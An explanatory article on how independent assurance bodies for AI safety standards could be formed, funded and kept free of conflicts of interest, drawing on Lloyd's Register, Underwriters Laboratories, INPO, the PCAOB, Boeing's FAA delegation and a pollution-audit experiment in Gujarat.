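# Independent assurance bodies for AI safety standards: how they are formed, paid and kept free of conflicts of interest

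## What is an independent assurance body, and what is it independent of?

Assurance means checking a claim about safety or quality against evidence and reporting the result to people who must rely on it. An independent assurance body is an organisation that assures claims it did not make and has no stake in. Accountancy firms do this for company accounts, and testing laboratories do it for smoke alarms and car seats. Assurance is new in artificial intelligence (AI). A few specialist organisations test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), sometimes before release, and developers, governments and researchers still disagree about how thorough the checks should be.

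The word "assurance" came from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system performs, evaluating its risks against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the results. A laboratory that tests a model and reports only to the developer may help the developer, but it gives no assurance to anyone else.

### Five jobs that people confuse

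A standard is an agreed document that says what a product, process or organisation should do, or how to test it. Standards bodies run the process of writing and approving standards. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not issue certificates. ISO's web guide *Conformity assessment* directs companies that want a certificate to an outside certification body. ISO's neutrality principle requires that a maker, a buyer and an independent body all be able to use the same standard. The standard therefore contains no rules about assessment, except those that make results repeatable.

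Assessing is a separate job, in which someone compares a particular product or company with the standard and reports the result. Accreditation bodies check the assessors. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines accreditation as a formal demonstration that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. For example, an accreditation body examines the laboratory that tests smoke alarms, but not the alarms themselves.

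Regulators can set binding rules and act against companies that break them, which are legal powers that none of these bodies need have. Accident investigators examine why something went wrong. A good reason to keep them separate from everyone else is that the cause may be a weak standard, a careless assessor or an inattentive regulator, and the people responsible are not well placed to report on their own failures.

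One organisation can do several of these jobs. ISO/IEC allow the owner of an assessment scheme (the rules for what assessors check and how) to be an assessor itself, a government authority or a trade association. A reader can therefore tell little about a body's independence from its name, and has to find out which jobs it does and for whom.

### Who does the checking, and what kind of check it is

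The same vocabulary classifies assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessor is the provider of the thing being assessed, or one of its designers, owners or investors. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in it, as a customer, a government purchasing agency or a regulator that enforces consumer law does. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

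ISO/IEC count an assessment as first-party if the developer controls the work, even when a hired consultant carries it out. An AI company may therefore describe a contractor as "external" when the work is first-party, for example if the contractor attacked its model under the company's own direction. Researchers sometimes define the term "third party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include an employee from another department.

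The kinds of check differ too:

- To test is to measure one or more characteristics by a set procedure, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses.
- To inspect is to examine the thing itself and judge whether it meets the requirements, using professional judgement where they are general. An inspector might examine the filter that a developer has placed in front of its model.
- To audit is to gather information and work out how far an organisation, process or product meets requirements fixed in advance. An auditor might read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release.
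- To certify is to issue a written statement, as a third party, that the evidence shows the requirements to be fulfilled. When the maker issues the statement, it is only a declaration.

AI researchers do not agree on what "audit" and "assurance" mean. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for wider work that also covers the system's development. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" in a broad sense that covers a company's safety decisions, information security and internal use of its models. So when a company announces an audit, readers still know little about what the auditor examined.

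### One claim, from criterion to reader

Take an invented claim. A developer announces: "Our model refuses to help with dangerous requests."

Nobody can check it as it stands, because it doesn't say which requests are dangerous, whether a vague half-answer counts as a refusal, or how many failures are too many. A checkable criterion would draw on several kinds of standard: one to define the terms, one to set out the test method and one to fix the passing score. UK government guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, would not be enough, since it covers the company's procedures and sets no pass mark for refusals. For the test method, an assessor might turn to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation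 and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that is trying to build shared ways of measuring advanced AI. If no outside body has written a criterion, the assessor usually has to use the developer's own policy, which means the developer is judged against a criterion it wrote itself.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model with 1,000 dangerous requests drawn at random from a large pool, and the model refuses every one. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 0.3% in this case. A service that receives a million such requests could therefore still answer 3,000 of them. The limit also applies only to requests sampled at random from a similar pool, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rewording a question until the model answers.

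An assessment result can also become outdated. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs from one model version to the next, or by chance, so a system that passed last month may behave differently today. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms a claim about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. An assessor can verify the claim "The model refused 1,000 requests in March", but "Our model refuses" is partly a promise about the future, and an assessor can only validate that part.

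In a mature field, an accreditation body checks the testers. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing such a system in January 2026. It would have an accreditation programme for auditors and, above it, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval.

The people who rely on the result come at the end of the chain. They might be a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, an insurer deciding whether to cover it, or a regulator deciding whether to step in. None of them ran the test, and most could not have. The certificate may also protect them less than they suppose, because it does not by itself carry any legal guarantee. If someone later uses the model to do harm, an investigator would have to go back through the whole chain to check whether the criterion was too narrow, the test was too easy, or the model was no longer the one that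 passed.

### Independent along four lines

ISO/IEC distinguish impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, from independence, which is freedom from someone else's control or authority. An assessor can have either without the other. Independence is much easier to write rules for, because outsiders can read a contract or a list of shareholders but cannot directly observe whether an assessor is objective.

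Others can control an AI assessor through its money, people, methods and publications. The working rules of SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, show how an assessor can protect itself against most of these forms of control. The rules build on a standard that SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, wrote for themselves.

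SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses which companies pay, and it accepts no funding that depends on the results. It still has a financial tie to the companies that pay, because a client that dislikes a report can decline to commission another.

An assurance body's staff can have personal ties to a developer, such as shares, friendships, a former job there or hopes of a future one. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, in both directions.

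Control over method means that the assessor chooses what to measure and how. SecureBio keeps that choice. It also asks for versions of a model without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got round them, but the developer can refuse. As Fathom observes, the access a developer grants shapes the whole method, so a developer can steer an assessment without giving instructions. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than insiders but may lack critical information that insiders have.

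Even a good assessment can be wasted if the developer controls what is published. SecureBio says it shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. It also says that when it withholds information, it states whether the omission affects the conclusions. Readers have to take its word that it keeps these published commitments.

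An assurance body can be independent in one respect but not in another. An evaluator funded entirely by charitable grants is financially independent of a developer, but if the access contract lets that developer veto the report, the public will read only what the developer allows. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, which would rule out a government pressuring an assessor to pass a favoured company.

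### Five threats to judgement

Accountants have spent longer than most professions cataloguing how an assessor's judgement goes wrong. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes their international code of ethics, lists five threats to that judgement (IESBA, 2025). The AI examples here are invented.

| Threat | What it means | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the assessor. | An evaluator earns half its income from one developer and is waiting to hear whether the contract will continue. |
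| Self-review | The assessor has to judge work that it or its colleagues did earlier. | A firm that helped to design a model's refusal training then grades the refusals. |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic. | A tester who has worked with the same safety team for four years accepts its explanation of an odd result without rerunning the test. |
| Advocacy | The assessor promotes the client's position until objectivity suffers. | An auditor urges legislators to trust a developer's safeguards while auditing them. |
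| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively. | A developer hints that a harsh report will cost the evaluator access to the next model. |

An accountant who finds a threat to compliance with the profession's principles must decide whether it is at an acceptable level. The test is whether a reasonable third party who knew the same facts, and who need not be an accountant, would conclude that the accountant was complying with those principles. If not, IESBA requires the accountant to remove the interest or relationship causing the threat, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, or turn the work down. An AI evaluator could already use the same test, but it has less practice in applying it and usually no professional body to discipline it for a self-serving answer.

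### Actual, apparent and institutional conflicts

A conflict of interest is a tie, such as money, employment or friendship, that could bias a person's or body's judgement. Having one is not in itself misconduct. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2003), in guidelines for public officials, distinguishes actual, apparent and potential conflicts. An official has an actual conflict if their private interests could improperly influence their official duties, whether or not they do. The conflict is apparent if the interests seem able to have that influence but are not. It is potential if it would become actual were the official to take on the relevant duties.

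An evaluator who owns shares in the AI developer they are testing has an actual conflict of interest, even if every score is honest. The conflict is only apparent if a newspaper reports the shareholding but the evaluator sold the shares a year before the work began. It is potential if the evaluator owns shares in a different developer that they may be asked to test next year.

In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on medicine from the US National Academies, a committee disputed the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts. It argued that every conflict is a matter of appearances, because outsiders can rarely establish what moved a decision-maker. The committee warned that talk of "merely perceived" conflicts encourages people to think nothing is wrong until someone proves bias, which is a different offence. Such talk also lets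 badly informed critics cast suspicion on proper conduct. The disagreement is narrow, since the OECD also treats the risk of influence as enough for an actual conflict. Under both positions, the most common defence, "I would never let it affect me", is irrelevant.

The committee preferred to ask how severe a conflict is. A conflict is more severe when the interest is larger, the relationship is longer or closer, the assessor has more freedom to make choices that nobody sees, or a bad decision would affect more people. It is less severe when someone independent reviews the work. Several of these factors make conflicts more severe for frontier AI evaluators, because evaluators make many small technical choices that nobody reviews, and a bad decision about a widely used model would affect a great many people.

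The conflicts described so far belong to individuals, and an organisation can often deal with them through recusal, where the conflicted person steps aside. Recusal does not work when the conflict belongs to the organisation itself. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a later chapter from the same committee, uses that term for cases where the finances of an institution, or of its senior officials, put the institution's main purpose at risk. If one developer's fees pay everybody's salary, any colleague who could take over has the same conflict.

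An institution's conflicts of interest are also harder to police from inside than an individual's. An individual usually has a superior who gains nothing from the conflict, but an institution's leaders may owe their jobs and reputations to the income that creates it. In a large organisation, there may also be no single office that knows about all the ties. The committee therefore wanted the governing board to take charge of these conflicts, but in a survey of American medical institutions published in 2008, only 38% of those that replied had a policy covering the institution's own financial interests. One medical society had gone further and capped the income itself, allowing no more than 5% of its operating budget to come from any one health-care company.

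### Why publishing everything is not enough

An alternative to independent assurance is for developers to publish their evidence and let anyone check it. Many people want more of this openness. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, for example, makes it the default to maximise transparency, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it.

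Yet even there the default has limits. According to a summary of the Canadian position by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, evaluators should withhold sensitive details such as test data on biological, chemical or cyber threats and insights into how to defeat a model's safeguards. For the invented refusal claim, for example, the most informative counter-evidence would be a list of the requests that got through and the model's answers, but publishing it would give everyone those answers. It would also spoil the test, since a developer could train its model to refuse those exact requests and little else.

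Brundage and colleagues add that companies have legitimate secrets, and that much of the evidence needs expert interpretation. A company also chooses what to disclose, and readers cannot tell what it left out. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by reading the confidential records and publishing a conclusion. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also accepts that outside assessors can confirm safety claims and bring independent methods, though only "where appropriate".

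Independent assurance moves trust from the developer to the assessor, which is a gain only if the developer has less influence over the assessor than over its own staff. As one check on this influence, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A regulator with both versions can see whether the redactions protect a secret or hide a bad result.

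## How did other safety-critical fields form their assurance bodies?

Safety-critical industries have created their assurance bodies in four main ways. Insurers backed the first assessors of ships and electrical goods because they had to pay for wrecks and fires. American nuclear operators jointly set up an assurance body after an accident at a single plant threatened the whole industry. The US Congress created an overseer for company auditors after a series of accounting scandals. The US aviation regulator let manufacturers' own employees do much of its checking. The founders' reasons for acting shaped who paid, who sat on the board and who saw the results.

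### Insurers found their own assessors

Marine insurers in eighteenth-century London often priced voyages by ships they had never seen. They had to rely on second-hand reports unless they went to inspect the ships themselves. In 1760, customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house formed a society to collect information about ships in one place. It employed retired sea captains as inspectors, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Our history*. The society's register graded each ship's hull with a letter and its equipment with a number, and "A1" meant a ship of the finest quality.

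The society now called Lloyd's Register was funded by subscriptions. Charlie Harris's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* (University of Oxford) describes how underwriters held almost all of the 11 committee seats and fined subscribers who showed its book of ship grades to outsiders. Shipbuilders paid nothing for an entry, so they could not buy a better grade, but they had little say in the grading. In 1797 the committee changed the rules so that a London-built ship could stay in the first class for 13 years, while an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. Angry shipowners started a rival register in 1799.

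Competition did not make the grades more accurate. Subscribers suspected both registers of grading for political reasons, and by 1833 the underwriters' book had 163 subscribers and the shipowners' book 75. The two registers merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new register attracted 721 subscribers, about three times as many as the old ones combined. Lower prices probably explain some of that growth, since a subscription now cost three guineas a year and the underwriters had charged ten.

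The merged society also tried to keep its surveyors honest. It paid those in the ports £150 to £200 a year, when skilled city workers earned about £50, presumably so they would not need bribes. It barred them from investing in any ship they inspected, and moved them between ports before they grew too friendly with the local shipbuilders. These are early safeguards against what accountants now call self-interest and familiarity threats.

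The society's main sanction was to strike a ship off the register, which would worry insurers. In 1874 it used this threat to stop owners overloading their ships, requiring three inches of hull above the waterline for every foot of depth in the hold. The owners of one steamer sued after the society suspended the ship's classification, but they lost. The judge held that the society's chief duty was to the public who relied on its grades. Parliament wrote the loading rule into law in 1890, by which time the society was classifying more than half of the world's shipping capacity. But the society was slow to accept new technology. In 1863 it refused to classify a steel ship, and Liverpool insurers had already started a separate register for iron ships.

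*Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, traces the company's origins to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Fire insurers had considered refusing to cover the fair, where miles of untried electrical wiring ran close to flammable jute and plaster. They brought in an electrical engineer, William Merrill, and agreed to insure it partly because of his inspections. In 1894 Merrill founded a testing laboratory with money from fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers. It carried out 75 tests the following year on a budget of $3,000.

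Underwriters Laboratories (UL) separated its finances from the insurers' national association in 1917, and its income came to depend on manufacturers' fees. The association feared lawsuits over test results, and UL's founder, William Merrill, wanted to end the suspicion that UL served the insurers. Shipowners now also pay to have their ships classified, and credit rating agencies similarly switched from charging readers to charging the companies they rate.

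UL took several precautions to stay independent of the manufacturers that paid it. Manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed, and about half failed. UL would not act as consulting engineer on a failed product, so its testers did not have to judge their own advice. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurers, reviewed the laboratory's findings, and UL required that members have no personal or business conflicts. After a product passed, inspectors visited the factory to check that production still matched the sample. However, while UL sent favourable results to insurers, buyers could learn of a failure only from a missing label.

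UL's first official test, of an asbestos paper in 1894, shows how an honest assessor can miss a danger. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but, contrary to the maker's claim, did not qualify as an electrical insulator. Insurers had founded the laboratory to prevent fires, so it tested for fire risk rather than harm to health. Fire tests by UL and others later helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and its fibres killed people who breathed them in.

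### Nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The next month, eight senior utility executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response, according to the National Academies. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. INPO writes performance criteria for plants, monitors their operating data and sends teams to inspect them. Its early inspectors were experienced plant operators, so they knew where to look for problems.

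INPO membership is voluntary, and INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs. One reason is that the Price-Anderson Act, a US law on nuclear liability, makes reactor owners collectively help to pay for a serious accident at anyone's plant. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the US nuclear regulator, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". Another reason is that one bad accident can turn the public against every reactor, which could threaten the future of the other utilities.

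Insurers add to the pressure. Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho makes the more cautious claim that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs INPO with legal powers that INPO lacks, so a utility that ignored INPO would still have to deal with NRC inspectors. The NRC has in effect handed INPO some of its authority over the training of operations and maintenance staff. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

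Chief executives do much of the enforcing. The head of one large utility group called their involvement "the key to the success of INPO" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A harsh review goes to a chief executive, who can spend money on repairs and has to face the heads of the other utilities. Good practice also saves money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

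It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement. US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a model in 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But a reactor that runs reliably is not necessarily safe from a rare disaster. The government also raised its standards over the same period, as an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee.

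INPO keeps its reviews private, which makes it easier for a plant to admit mistakes to experts from rival utilities. But it also means that people who live near a reactor cannot read its review, compare it with those of other plants or judge whether INPO was too lenient. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. The NRC now plans to cut its own plant inspections, and Nieh has justified the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the cuts go ahead, outsiders would have to rely more heavily on INPO reviews that they cannot see.

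Voluntary membership is also under strain. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in the US Department of Energy's pilot programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. Newcomers have not yet seen the savings that established utilities have, and a former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to regard INPO as red tape.

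### Congress creates an overseer for auditors

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. Until then, the US accounting profession had largely policed itself. After more scandals emerged, Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of companies that sell shares to the public.

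The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers audit firms, writes the standards for their audits, inspects their work and disciplines them. It is a private non-profit corporation, so it can match private-sector pay, but it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The SEC appoints its board and must approve its rules.

Congress wanted accountants' knowledge on the board without giving accountants control of it. Exactly two of the five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, they must have been out of practice for at least five years before being appointed. All five members work full time, serve at most two five-year terms, and may take no money from an audit firm except a fixed pension. These limits address financial conflicts well but address loyalty to former employers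 less well, because a member may still have spent a whole career at a firm that the board inspects.

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on public companies and brokers. Under the U.S. Code, the levy covers whatever part of the budget audit firms' registration and annual fees do not. Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reported that the board planned to raise $280.3 million from companies and $25.7 million from brokers for 2026. An audit firm that dislikes an inspection therefore cannot cut off the inspector's income. But the audited company still pays for the audit itself.

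The SEC, however, can put financial pressure on the PCAOB, because it must approve the board's budget and levy. The levy for 2026 was 18% lower than in 2025, and the board expected to lose 47 staff. In November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with 100 or more public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select most audits for review because they look risky, and a few at random. They check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The most serious deficiencies go into Part I.A of a report that the PCAOB must publish. A deficiency listed there means the audit was inadequate, but the company's accounts may still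 be correct.

The PCAOB initially keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret, and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. On 1 September 2026 it released further parts of two old reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). The delay gives firms a reason to fix the problems, but their clients may not learn of them for a year.

The Big Four's inspection results have improved sharply in recent years. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares the PCAOB's 2025 inspections of the six largest firms, published in August 2026, with those of earlier years. At the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. The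 other two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved but were still at 34% and 33% in 2025. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

The Big Four's combined total of deficient audits fell from 50 out of 255 to 20 out of 256, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the firms' deficiency rate would have been between 14% and 17% if earlier trends had continued. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from better auditing, gentler inspections or a different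 choice of audits to inspect.

Kramer points out that firms can challenge a draft report before publication, first to the board and then to the SEC. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members. The board's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked at Ernst & Young. Neither the board nor the SEC had said whether these officials stepped aside from that firm's case. Kramer concedes that his suspicion is speculative, and outsiders cannot check it because the law keeps the drafts confidential.

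Comparisons may soon become even harder. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, the board plans to inspect firms' overall systems of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in individual audits. The change could expose the causes of bad audits, but it could also eliminate the one simple figure outsiders can follow from year to year.

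### Boeing employees check Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for US aircraft and decides whether a design meets them. It has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. This is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and a government agency struggles to match their salaries. But the engineers who act for the FAA still depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

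Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Brundage and colleagues, drawing on later inquiries, report that the FAA had delegated more and more certification work to Boeing, until the company was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In Boeing's internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers who wanted to stay on schedule often overruled technical experts.

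Most of these employees did not report pressure or fear, but a crash can result if even one expert keeps quiet about one dangerous part. In 2020, Congress limited manufacturers' self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Commercial aviation is still exceptionally safe compared with other ways of travelling, and delegation was part of the system that achieved this. Delegation becomes more dangerous when a regulator hands over so much work that it no longer has the expertise to notice what its delegates have missed.

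### The five arrangements compared

| | Lloyd's Register, after the 1834 merger | UL, after 1917 | INPO | PCAOB | Boeing staff acting for the FAA, before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Underwriters and others in shipping | An engineer, with backing from insurers and some manufacturers | Nuclear utilities | Congress | The FAA, with powers from Congress |
| Who pays | Subscribers, including large insurers | Manufacturers, pass or fail | Member utilities | Public companies and brokers, through a levy | Boeing |
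| Who controls the board | Merchants, underwriters and shipowners in equal numbers | Insurers had a strong voice; one of their executives was chair from 1921 to 1938 | Member utilities | The SEC appoints all five members | No separate board; the staff worked under Boeing managers |
| Who writes the standard | The society | UL for products; UL and two fire-safety bodies for installation | INPO | The PCAOB, with SEC approval | The FAA |
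| Who may publish | The society, to subscribers | UL, which circulated favourable results | INPO, to its members only | The PCAOB, which must publish but keeps some findings secret | The FAA announces approvals; much of the evidence stays private |
| What happens after a failure | The ship loses its class and worries insurers | The product gets no label | Other utilities, insurers and the regulator apply pressure | The firm faces published criticism or sanctions | The FAA can refuse approval or ground the aircraft |

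### What the stronger bodies share, and what AI lacks

These cases are not a representative sample, because fewer histories exist of bodies that failed early. The account of UL's rigour also comes from UL itself. Still, the other bodies differ from Boeing's arrangement in ways that help to explain their strength.

In the stronger cases, someone outside the assessed organisation would lose money if the assessor was wrong, and could act on the assessor's findings. Insurers could refuse to cover a ship, and utilities could put pressure on the operator of a badly run reactor because they would share the cost of an accident. AI has no close equivalent. Developers do not pay for one another's accidents, and they compete for customers far more directly than the regional utilities of 1979 did, so they have more to lose by opening up to their peers. Insurers have yet to take up the role they played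 in shipping. In January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, insurers were still waiting for governments to rule on requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, put generating demand for assurance first among its priorities.

The stronger assessors also had the access they needed. UL's inspectors visited factories, INPO's visit nuclear plants, and the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect. AI developers mostly grant access through private contracts and can even influence when an assessment takes place, according to Brundage and colleagues.

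None of these bodies relied for income on passing any particular ship, product or firm. Some AI evaluators, such as SecureBio, have voluntarily adopted a similar rule, but they could drop it. AI also has no equivalent of the PCAOB's levy, which brings in money even if the assessed firms are unhappy.

A standard needs evidence about what goes wrong. Lloyd's Register based its shipbuilding rules on a study of which ships had lasted and which had sunk, and revised them as builders moved from wood to iron. AI assessors have a much shorter record of failures to learn from, and the models change within months. Assessors could begin by collecting reports of small failures from every developer, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did with nuclear plant operators, but developers would have to agree to share the reports or a government would have to require it.

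The most powerful assurance bodies also had a public authority behind them. British courts upheld Lloyd's Register's right to remove a ship from its register, and the NRC and SEC can act where INPO and the PCAOB cannot. Partly for this reason, the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI is modelled on the PCAOB. But public backing also carries a risk, because the government can cut an assurance body's budget and replace its board.

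## What happens when the assessed company pays the assessor?

In most markets for assurance, the company under assessment chooses its assessor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. AI assurance has largely followed this model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and these companies.

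Charging the assessed company is convenient because the company that benefits from a certificate pays for it, and nobody has to raise a tax. But an auditor who reports problems may lose a customer.

### The auditor's calculation

Imagine an auditor that cares only about money and has just found a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the client may not hire it again. If it hides the fault, someone may find out later. The auditor will report the fault only if

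**p × L ≥ d × V**

where:

- *p* is the chance that someone discovers a false report
- *L* is what the auditor then loses, through fines, lawsuits, a lost licence or the departure of other clients
- *d* is the amount by which bad news lowers the auditor's chance of being rehired
- *V* is the value of the future work.

The left side is the average cost of lying and the right side is the average cost of honesty.

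In an example with invented numbers, a client's future work is worth $3 million to the auditor. Reporting bad news would cut the chance of keeping that work from 90% to 50%, so *d* is 0.4 and honesty costs the auditor $1.2 million on average. If concealment has a 5% chance of being discovered, the loss on discovery must reach $24 million, eight times the value of the future work, for concealment to cost as much on average as honesty.

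Few small auditors have $24 million to lose. An auditor whose assets and future business are worth $5 million will go bankrupt once it loses that much, however large the fine, so raising penalties works only up to a limit. When the client is a big company, *V* can be enormous. POGO's *Accounting’s Big Lie*, from a US watchdog group, notes that big companies can pay their auditors tens of millions of dollars a year, with no fixed end date. *V* can also be something other than money. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI assessors need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so even an evaluator that charges nothing has that access to lose.

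Random assignment reduces *d* to zero. If an outside authority picks the auditor at random each year, the client's opinion has no effect on who gets the next job. The auditor then loses no work by being honest, and even a small risk of discovery is enough to make lying unattractive. Re-checking raises *p*. If a second team repeats a random fifth of all audits and always spots a false report, *p* rises from 5% to at least 20%, and the loss needed in the example drops from $24 million to $6 million or less.

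The inequality leaves out bribes and the cost of doing the work. An auditor with no reason to lie can still save money by skipping checks. The inequality also assumes that auditors know when they are misreporting. Max Bazerman and other researchers, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, think that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. An auditor who believes a flattering report does not fear discovery, so a larger penalty would do little to change the report.

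### An experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these factories hired and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could decertify any who filed inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

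When the economists arrived, the regulator, the auditors and the factories already agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which changed four things at once:

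- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

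Near the end, the researchers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings might be re-checked. The researchers could then compare the pollution that auditors reported with what the factories were releasing.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in the experiment | 240 | 233 |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
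| Auditors' dust readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust, while the re-checks found that 59% did. The new system made false reporting much rarer but did not end it, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), where a false reading attracts little attention.

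Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Better auditors signing up for the new system therefore does not explain the result. The difference also suggests that much of the old bias was a response to incentives rather than an error auditors couldn't avoid.

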